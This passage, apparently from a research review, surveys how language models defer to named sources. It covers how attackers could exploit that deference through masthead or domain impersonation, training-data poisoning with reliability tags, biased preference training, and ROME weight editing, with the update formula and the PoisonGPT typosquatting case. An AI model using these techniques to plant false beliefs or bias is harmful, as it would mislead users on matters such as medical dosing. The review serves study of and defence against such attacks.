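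Liao and Cao also attributed two versions of the same story to each outlet, one with named sources and public records and one with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet affected the model's answers about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence did. The model answered yes at odds of about 5 to 1 for a poorly sourced story under a trusted masthead, and no at nearly 3 to 1 for a well-sourced story under a distrusted one. The main question asked about the source rather than the story, so a careful person might also answer it by looking at the masthead. But the model could tell the two versions apart. When they asked it whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

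*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap in text. Models accepted made-up statistics from one participant in a group discussion, though they could detect the same fabrication in isolation.

Work on medical questions suggests that deference can affect a model's internal processing as well as the wording of its answer. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints to people with different levels of expertise. In three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the signal for the correct answer disappeared at a late layer, and more completely as the supposed expert's status rose. Step-by-step reasoning only partly restored it.

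Kumar and Chopra found that deference to sources is largely separate from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which developers already train against. In three families of open models, removing one internal pattern associated with sources cut the models' compliance with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the pattern associated with users had a much smaller effect. A model that has learned to contradict its user may therefore still defer to a verified-source note.

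### Are the preferences reasonable?

Many of these preferences look sensible, since the *New England Journal of Medicine* is a better guide to medicine than an anonymous post. Liao and Cao think most of the trust they measured is warranted. In Song's data, sites whose items met users' requirements well tended to have higher ratings, so an agent that favours those sites might be using a fair rule of thumb. It could have learned that rule in training. Song and colleagues deliberately produced the same rule through training with invented shops.

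Schuster and colleagues argue that trust in institutions is generally good, but that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture an agency, and people on the margins of society sometimes know more about their own situation than officials do. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, though a ranking by source type would put the newspaper first.

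When a source contradicts a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule implies that the model should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than the probability the model gives its own answer. For example, if the source is right 90% of the time, the model should switch if it is 80% sure of its answer but not if it is 95% sure. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) uses this rule as a benchmark and reports that Qwen2.5-7B learned to follow it, accepting reliable sources and rejecting unreliable ones. In these tests, however, the source announced its own reliability, and a dishonest source could announce any figure.

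*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models questions with four options and a hint from a source with a stated accuracy between 0% and 100%. On average, both models moved towards the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance, which is 25%. If the source's errors fall evenly on the other options, a hint from a source that is right a fraction r of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% the multiplier is 1, so the hint should have no effect. At 10% it is one third, so the model should move away from the suggestion.

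The effect of one user repeating himself is equally hard to justify. Song's inversions are more debatable, because a shopper might accept a slightly worse match from a shop that gives refunds. When the preferred shop's listing gave no price, agents in that study sometimes explained their choice by assuming the shop was cheap. To test this, the researchers added the same suitable price to both products. The preferred shop's share fell from 88% to 59% in one model, but by only 3 points, to about 94%, in Qwen3.5-27B. Guesses about price therefore explain little of the preference in at least some models.

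### Borrowing a trusted name

Even a well-founded preference helps an impostor, because the model has no direct way to check who wrote the text it reads, and a name that deserves more trust is more useful to impersonate. Liao and Cao point out that someone could make a weak story pass as credible by putting it under a respected masthead in a screenshot. In most of the models they tested, the outlet's name outweighed the article's evidence, and in four of the seven its web address did too. Neither an author's byline nor a quoted authority outweighed the evidence in any of them. An impostor therefore has a reason to copy the publisher's identity rather than add impressive quotations.

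Models recognise a source better under some names than others. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its ordinary name, but in 53% under its handle on the social network X and 51% under its X address. The organisation lost most of its advantage, apparently because the model didn't connect the handle or address with it. Models did better when a handle or address resembled the source's name, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a lookalike. Their test used genuine handles and addresses, so it doesn't show how often a fake one would succeed.

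The web address is probably the impostor's main obstacle. Anyone can write a newspaper's name at the top of a page, but publishing at the newspaper's own address requires access to its site. If the assistant's software passes on the true address, the model receives an address that conflicts with the name on the page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested search agents with 528 manipulated sources, but it doesn't show which of the two influences a model more, because its rules forbade impersonating real institutions.

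An attacker can sometimes publish under a trusted domain without faking it. Song and colleagues identified each source by its domain, so a product from an independent seller on Amazon counts as an Amazon item. A clinic could post on a respected platform that accepts outside contributions, and its text would appear under the platform's domain. Attackers can also write pages that imitate an authority's style and are aimed at search systems.

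Borrowed trust doesn't carry over to the attacker's own source. If the clinic's owner passes off a page as a drug regulator's, the assistant may accept the page's claims, including new ones, but it won't find the clinic's own website any more credible. He has to repeat the deception for every claim, and it stops working once the assistant or its operator can tell his pages from the regulator's. To make the assistant defer to the clinic itself, he would have to change something in the model, its memory or its instructions.

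### Weakening the preferences

Telling a model to ignore sources has had mixed results. When Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any outlet, the AllSides selections barely changed, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition, which moved the answers in the right direction but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. Liao and Cao asked their vision-language model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, and the outlet's influence on conflicting cases fell by 89%, compared with 41% when they adjusted the model's internal numbers. The instruction may have worked partly because it asked the model to judge the credibility of the evidence instead of the source.

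In Song's experiments, telling a model in the system prompt that a shop's address had nothing to do with its prices changed selections by at most about one point. Telling it that the less favoured shop usually had low prices cut the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%. It seems easier to give a model another reason for choosing than to make it disregard one it already has. But Song's more effective prompt worked by making a claim in favour of one shop, whether or not it was true, and an operator could use the same kind of sentence to favour a business partner.

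Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to make it less sensitive to repetition. They kept one copy of the model fixed as a teacher and trained a small set of added weights on a second copy, the student. The teacher was given each conflict without repetition. The student was trained to match the teacher's answer on both that version and one in which a table appeared twice, with the repeated version weighted four times as heavily. Training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users.

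The researchers combined this training with a prompt about credibility. When an agency's claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference. When the competing claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

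The method transferred to kinds of source the model hadn't trained on, but it isn't known whether it would work on ordinary web pages. It would not protect against impersonation. The student learns to keep the teacher's ranking of sources, so an attacker who can no longer persuade the model by repeating a claim still has good reason to falsely attribute the claim to an agency.

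## Teaching a model during training which source to trust

If the clinic's owner could influence a model's training, he might teach it to trust the clinic's own website.

Training could change a model's trust in a source in two ways. The model could come to favour any text it reads under the source's name. It could also come to learn more from the source's documents than from others, so that the source's claims affect its weights more as training continues. Researchers call the second change implicit meta-learning. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is implicit because nobody programs the model to do it.

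### Two tags with different records

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested for this effect in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They needed sources that were new to the model, so they used tags of six random characters, with one tag standing for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one.

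The data covered 4,000 famous people, most of whom the researchers renamed with random aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a real name, representing a claim by the tagged source that, for example, xyz is Cleopatra. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality.

In stage one, the model trained on material about 70% of the people. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person it named. For example, if it identified xyz as a particular queen, the answers described xyz as a queen. The answers never fitted definitions with the unreliable tag, so a definition could identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK. No document mentioned reliability, so the model could learn how reliable each tag was only by connecting definitions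 in some documents with answers in others.

In stage two, the model trained only on definitions, all for new aliases and new people. Some definitions carried the reliable tag, some the unreliable one, and some a third tag new to the model. This time all the definitions were correct, but the training data contained no answers to confirm them. The researchers then asked six questions about each new alias. Nothing in stage two rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so any difference had to come from stage one.

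The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag than about those whose definitions carried the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags and aliases and a new division of the people into groups. They call the difference "small but significant" and show it in graphs rather than giving a number. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference came from making more use of the definitions with the reliable tag when it answered, rather than from memorising them better.

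This comes fairly close to source deference, because the model gave more weight to new claims that shared only the tag with the earlier ones.

### A tag with no record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags grew, but the model did best on aliases from the third tag, which it had never seen before stage two. The researchers say they are unsure why.

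A gap between the two tags doesn't show whether the model learned to trust one more or the other less. If a new tag with no record does better than both, the model may mainly have learned in stage one to discount the unreliable tag. The clinic's owner wants the model to trust his website more than an unknown one, and on this test the training would not have helped him, though it might have helped him discredit a rival. However, when the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once, the reliable tag did better than the new one. That is closer to ordinary training, in which confirmed and unconfirmed claims are mixed together.

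The unreliable tag was also wrong every time, so the model may have learned it to mean "is not". To check this, the researchers skipped stage one and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model then did better with "is" when they asked for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country. The random tags had affected answers to both kinds of question, so reading the unreliable tag as "is not" probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

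Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time, so the researchers also tested tags that were right only some of the time. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and went by whether a definition agreed with the answers in its training data. As the difference in reliability grew, the model favored the more reliable tag more strongly. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model relied on the tags more than on the answers. It took up the more reliable tag's false definitions more than the less reliable tag's true ones, even though the training data contradicted the false definitions.

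An attacker could try to exploit this by publishing accurate claims for a long time and then adding a few false ones. He might not even need the accurate claims, because in these experiments a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data is true. Someone who supplied both a source's claims and the documents that seem to confirm them could make the source count as reliable using only false claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might poison a model in this way without anyone intending it.

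### Why the model learns more from one tag

The proposed explanation is based on gradients. Training calculates a gradient for each piece of text, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable. If the gradient for the definition "xyz is Cleopatra" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the answer "xyz was a queen", a step that teaches the model the definition also makes the answer more probable. If the two gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition and its answers will hardly change.

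Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that stage one moves the weights to a point where the reliable tag's definitions line up with the matching answers and the unreliable tag's definitions do so less. To test this, they calculated an average over n people with k questions each:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ cos(dᵢ, qᵢⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the gradient for the definition of person i, and qᵢⱼ is the gradient for the j-th question and answer about that person. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers calculated the average on stage-two material before the model had trained on any of it. The average was higher for the reliable tag, so the model was already set to learn more from new claims with that tag.

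The rest of the evidence is less clear. The distance between the gradients, another measure of alignment, showed no difference or possibly a difference in the opposite direction, perhaps because the reliable tag's gradients were longer. According to earlier theory, training on larger batches should weaken alignment. Larger batches did weaken the effect, which nearly disappeared when a batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model's answers also got worse in general, so the comparison is largely inconclusive. The researchers think alignment is part of the mechanism but don't claim to explain it fully.

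If they are right, the tag matters while the model is learning, not while it is answering. In another experiment that supports this, they trained simple classifiers to predict which tag had defined the alias from the model's internal activity as it answered. For definitions in the standard word order, the classifiers did no better than guessing. So the model probably wasn't recalling where it had read about xyz and then deciding whether to rely on it. An assistant that had learned from a favoured website in this way might be unable to report where its claims came from.

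When the researchers placed each definition directly before the question, the model showed a different kind of trust. After stage one alone, it relied on definitions with the reliable tag and ignored those with the unreliable tag, even for aliases it had not seen before. This is a source preference like those in the previous section, except that fine-tuning created it and the tags were random characters. This preference may be more useful than the earlier result to an attacker who wants an assistant to trust the pages it fetches.

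Implicit meta-learning also depended on details that an attacker couldn't always arrange. When a definition gave the person's name before the alias, the model couldn't name the person behind the alias, and the tags made no difference on that test. In the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about one billion weights and grew with model size. The effect seems fairly general, since it also appeared in an image classifier and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. But all the datasets were artificial, with no ordinary web pages.

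### Two news sites that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) used source names that resemble those of real outlets rather than random strings. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented news sites, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached, which matched one site or the other. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its own. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

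| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. In the last row, neither site was better, and the model's slight lean towards TechNews may be due to chance.

A reader who has to choose between two conflicting descriptions should always choose the more reliable site's version, even if that site is only slightly more reliable. So the third row is not evidence of excessive trust, although the model followed the better site 92% of the time and that site was right 75% of the time. The experiment shows that the model learned which site to prefer, but it doesn't measure how much the model trusted either one.

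This experiment adds evidence from a much larger model and from sources that openly contradict each other. But the model was trained on the descriptions of the 20 test chatbots in the same round as everything else, so the result doesn't isolate a change in later learning as the two-stage experiment does. This experiment also tested only whether the model could recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model would behave as the more reliable site described, the early results were inconclusive.

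A model can recall information much more often than it uses it. In a related experiment without news sites, the researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 paraphrases of each chatbot's description. When the training included no example conversations, the model acted on the descriptions only 17% of the time. An assistant might similarly repeat the clinic's recommended dose when asked for it but fail to use it when working out how many tablets a child needs.

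### Training with web addresses attached

In both experiments, the training data showed the model where each claim came from. In standard pretraining, the model often receives a page's text without its address, so it might not learn a clinic's track record from the clinic's pages unless they name the clinic.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) restored each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, by placing it in front of the text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model had to predict only the text. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

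Training rewards a model for predicting text, and a page's address helps with that just as much if the site always publishes falsehoods. Gao and colleagues give the example of Tim Cook, the head of Apple, who appears online both in biographies and in the joke that Tim doesn't cook anymore. If the address shows that a page comes from a humour site, the model can predict the joke more easily and needn't confuse it with the biography. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learned which sites tell the truth and concentrated on those.

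The researchers also tried replacing the addresses with hashes, which are meaningless strings, and with topic labels. They concluded that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. Grouping alone is enough to explain the faster learning, but the result doesn't rule out that the model also learned which sources were reliable. A model can learn to associate even a meaningless string with reliability, as happened with Krasheninnikov's tags.

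Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a similar result from Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that a fixed string at the start of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li defined usefulness by how often documents on the subject appeared, not by whether they were accurate.

Addresses also changed what the finished model wrote. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address before the question, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site also helped, so the model was probably using the words in the address as a cue for what kind of text to write, and its better answers may only have come from imitating a quiz site.

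To test whether a model learns to trust one site over another, researchers would have to train it on two sites that contradict each other, confirm one site's earlier claims elsewhere in the training data, and then ask the model about new claims without showing an address. Gao and colleagues had a different aim and didn't try this. A true address would still hinder impostors in training, as it does in a search, and it might also help a model learn to treat a particular site as reliable or unreliable.

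### A shop's name as a shortcut

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to attach a reputation to a name. Song and colleagues deliberately produced a source preference using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on two responses to a request so that the better one becomes more likely.

The researchers trained models on 5,000 pairs of responses, favouring the response in each pair that chose whichever of two products better met the shopper's requirements. They labelled the products with invented shop names and varied how often a target shop had the better one. They then tested the models on pairs of equally suitable products. They repeated the training with Amazon as the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as its rival. The ranges below cover three models with 8 or 9 billion weights.

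| How often the target shop had the better product in training | How often models chose the invented target shop | How often models chose Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| No training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for judging quality. They kept using it even when the products were equally good, so the name determined many choices it should not have affected.

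In every training example, the favoured response correctly chose the more suitable product. An attacker could therefore bias a model using examples that would each pass inspection. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to count how often each shop's name appeared on the better product.

Song and colleagues suggest the remedy in the second row of the table. When Amazon had the better product in exactly half the pairs, training removed nearly all of the models' initial preference. A developer would first have to know which sources to balance. Balancing would also remove a preference that a source had earned by offering better products.

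This experiment measures only choice, so a model trained in this way might recommend the clinic more often and still doubt its dosing advice.

### A field whose contents the model accepts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied something closer to belief. They tried to make a model accept any claim that appeared in one marked field of its prompt. They wanted this for safety research, because testers sometimes need a model to act as if a false situation were real.

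Their method builds on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents written as though a chosen claim were true. Normally each new claim needs its own round of training. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained on up to 10,000 different claims, each placed in the field and followed by a document that treated it as true. Their main training mixture also included true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. The mixture included ordinary requests too, with the field empty, missing or filled with something irrelevant.

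They then tested the model, Qwen3-8B, on false claims that it had never trained on. On simple questions, it answered as if the claim in the field were true at a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 to the rate. Adding documents about the same claims helped much less. In a test with 40 training claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The model seems to have learned a rule about the field, instead of a list of claims, because the training claims were varied.

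The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally treated the claims as false. They translated its internal activity into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. For a false claim in the field, these words came up strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they came up about as weakly as they did for a true claim.

The headline rates warrant caution. They were supposed to count only answers that used the claim without citing the prompt as its source, but they may include some that did cite it. An appendix that leaves those answers out gives lower rates, about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000. The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citations rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range. A larger model, with 27 billion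 weights, followed the field about 90% of the time but did so without citing it at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the field openly, as it might follow an instruction.

When a user twice objected that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the trained model also stuck to it less often than models trained on that claim alone. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the field. This improved several results, but it may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the field.

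Claims about events after the model's training data ended were another weak point. The model had nothing to compare them with, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. Much of what an attacker's source published would be about such events.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the field behaves like a source with a very high r for claims on any subject. But whoever writes the prompt fills in the field, and the field has no reputation outside the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether a publisher's name, or a web page that copied the field's markers, could have the same effect.

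### Credible names that made little difference

One set of results seems to contradict all this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to plant single claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the model often used them in related reasoning and defended them when challenged. In an appendix, they tested whether the documents' apparent credibility mattered. They had Claude rewrite the documents with fictional people and institutions, or no recognisable ones, and change as little else as possible. Neither version made a clear difference to how far the model accepted the claim.

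Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance somewhat, particularly in a test that showed the model highly technical text. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of an authoritative tone may not have caused the drop. Slocum and colleagues conclude that apparent credibility matters less than whether the documents agree with one another and directly support the claim.

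### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in ways that could account for the disagreement.

| What marked the source | Did training give it a record? | Was it visible when the model answered? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tag | Yes | No, except in one variant | Answers about new aliases |
| News site's name | Yes | No | Recall of new descriptions |
| Shop's name | Yes | Yes | Choice between equally good products |
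| Marked field | Yes, the documents always agreed with it | Yes | Use of new claims |
| Names inside documents | No | No | Acceptance of one planted claim |

In the first four rows, the model could improve its predictions or its reward by learning what the mark meant. Slocum and colleagues' documents offered no such benefit. The people and institutions in them had only the reputations the model had learned in pretraining, and no other document proved any of them right or wrong.

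Their documents also all agreed. A source's reliability matters most when sources disagree or when there are few of them. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.10 and treats every document as an independent report. If each source is right 60% of the time, each document multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability passes 0.99 after 17 documents. If each source is right 90% of the time, it passes 0.99 after four. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents per claim, enough to erase the difference between a good source and a poor one under these assumptions. Language models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but Schuster's experiments also showed that repetition can outweigh a source's standing.

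So the results are probably compatible, but if the preferences for agencies and newspapers that Schuster and colleagues measured also governed what models learn in training, the names in Slocum's documents might have had at least a small effect. Either the preferences work mainly when a model is reading, or the large number of documents hid their influence. Training a model on a small number of documents in which two institutions contradict each other could help separate these explanations.

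The clinic's owner apparently doesn't need a prestigious name to get an assistant to assert one claim, provided he can get enough consistent documents into its training. But for the assistant to accept the clinic's future claims, the training has to give the clinic's name a track record, which many documents about a single claim don't do.

### Who could run such training

Someone who distributes altered open-weight models could use any of these methods, because he controls all the training of his copy. The training takes little computing power. One run of the two-stage experiment on the 2.8-billion-weight model took about six hours on a single graphics processor. An operator that fine-tunes its own version of a model could do the same to the model its customers use, and so could an insider with access to a developer's training data. An insider who selects comparisons for preference training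 might have the easiest job, since he could leave every judgement correct and change only which sources appear beside the better answers.

A web publisher is in a much weaker position. He can write his own pages, but he usually can't write the other documents that would confirm their claims. He also doesn't control whether the developer keeps web addresses in the training data, how it mixes and filters that data or how large its batches are. He could build a record of accuracy as an honest publisher would, by publishing accurate claims that the rest of the web confirms. The result for tags that were right 95% of the time suggests that he could then add some false claims and still be trusted. Nobody has shown that this works in the pretraining of a large commercial model.

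No published experiment seems to have trained a model to accept or reject new factual claims from a named real source. Song's experiment with Amazon comes closest. It used a real name, and training pushed the models' preference strongly in either direction, but it tested which products they chose and was presented as a way to reduce bias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested new claims but used meaningless tags as sources. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model used new claims in its reasoning, but their source was a field in the prompt. An attack on behalf of the clinic would have to combine these results. It would also have to make the model trust the clinic more than a source with no record, which training with the meaningless tags didn't consistently achieve.

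## Rewriting single facts in a model's weights

Someone who distributes altered copies of an open-weight model can replace one fact with another without training the model, by calculating a small change to its weights. Researchers call this knowledge editing. It can plant a single claim very precisely, but it is less clear whether it can make the model defer to a chosen source.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

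ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the standard example of knowledge editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it to study how models store facts, and presented it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The paper describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle.

To find where a model looks up the object of a fact, researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to its internal numbers for the subject's name. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original numbers for only the last token of the name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately, contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

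Meng and colleagues therefore treat the feed-forward part of a middle layer as a store of keys and values. When the model reaches the end of the subject's name, the layer calculates a key, which is a list of numbers that identifies the subject. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get the value, which contains what the model has memorised about the subject.

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that the layer already stores, and let the columns of V be their values, so that WK is approximately V. An editor picks a key k\* for the subject and a new value v\*, then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that

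minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The constraint makes the layer return the new value for the chosen key. The minimisation keeps the other values as close as possible to what they were. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys, which describes the directions they tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. Dividing by the single number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* scales the change so that it closes the gap exactly.

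The formula comes from ordinary least squares. Without the constraint, the best W satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a term, giving ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update.

The change to W is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. It moves every value along the same line, Λ, and the key determines only how far and in which direction.

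To find k\*, Meng and colleagues averaged the key over 50 short random texts followed by the subject's name. To find v\*, they searched for a value that made the new object probable. They also penalised changes in how the model continued "[subject] is a", so that the model would still treat the subject as the same kind of thing.

### An edit worked by hand

An example with two-number keys shows where side effects come from. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. An attacker wants it to return (0, 1) for the key (1, 0).

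The layer currently returns (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity matrix gives Ŵ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

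The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so the layer adds 0.6 times (−1, 1) to its value. If the edited key stands for the clinic, the third key might stand for a hospital with a similar name. The edit would then also change the model's knowledge of that hospital, although nobody intended it to.

C limits this damage for common keys. Suppose the layer stores nine more keys at (0.6, 0.8). C then has rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and after the same edit (0.6, 0.8) returns about (0.51, 0.89), close to its old value. But (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, now returns about (0.64, 0.36). Such conflicts are much easier to avoid in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions. Still, the formula best protects the kinds of key that are common in the Wikipedia sample, which could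 leave obscure subjects such as rare diseases less protected.

### How precise the edits are

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a low probability. An edit succeeded if it made the false answer more probable than the true one. They also checked whether neighbouring subjects, which share the original true answer, kept it after the edit. The table gives results for 2,000 test cases on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

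| Method | False object preferred | The same with reworded prompts | Neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only one of these methods whose edits carried over to reworded prompts without badly damaging neighbouring facts. But it can still change more than the edited statement. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model generates plausible new claims that have no basis in evidence.

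ROME's edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they have different subjects.

### Editing as an attack

Meng and colleagues also warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation. Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, demonstrated this in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe using ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two announced what they had done.

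Huynh and Hardouin report that the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a set of tests for toxic language. This result is weak evidence of whether factual tests would have caught the edit. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting their company's tool for tracing where models come from. Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

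Chen, Huang and colleagues studied such attacks more systematically in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024; published in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference). They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 200 pieces of misinformation. Half were common, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. The other half were obscure, such as the claim that osteoblasts (bone-forming cells) impede the formation of insulation around nerves. The researchers used ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing, which puts the false claim in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

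The table shows the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that matched the planted claim. The standard question uses the subject's usual name, and the other question uses a different name, such as "immunizations" for vaccines.

| Method | Common claims, standard question | Common claims, different name | Obscure claims, standard question | Obscure claims, different name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90% | 72% | 52% | 29% |
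| Fine-tuning | 88% | 86% | 67% | 62% |
| In-context editing | 76% | 66% | 60% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that obscure misinformation is generally harder to inject. This held in all 15 combinations of model and method for questions that used a different name for the claim's subject. On the standard questions, however, obscure claims were injected more successfully in six of the 15. Perhaps a model can learn the wording of an obscure claim but has too little information about the subject to link it to another name. If so, an edit about a rare disease might fail when a parent asks about the disease by an everyday name.

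The wording of some test questions also encouraged the false answer. For example, a model asked what vaccines are claimed to contain could reasonably answer "microchips", because some people do claim that. Before any editing, Llama3-8B gave the planted answer to 10% of the reworded questions about common claims, compared with 1% of the standard ones. The models also had to answer in a short phrase, which left little room to express doubt.

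### One biased sentence

Chen and colleagues also planted stereotypes, and these edits had wider effects. They used questions whose context didn't contain the answer, such as which of two people was bad at maths, so the only unbiased reply was that nobody could tell. After they used ROME to plant biased statements about gender in Llama3-8B, the model gave the planted answer 92% of the time, up from 44%.

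Planting a single biased statement also increased biased answers about other groups. For example, after an edit that linked secretaries with women, Llama3-8B named a Black person as a thief in an unrelated question. Before the edit, it had answered "Unknown". ROME and fine-tuning increased biased answers in most categories, while in-context editing had much less effect. The size of the effect depended heavily on which sentence the researchers planted. With fine-tuning, the standard deviation across five sentences reached 21.8 percentage points for one pair of categories.

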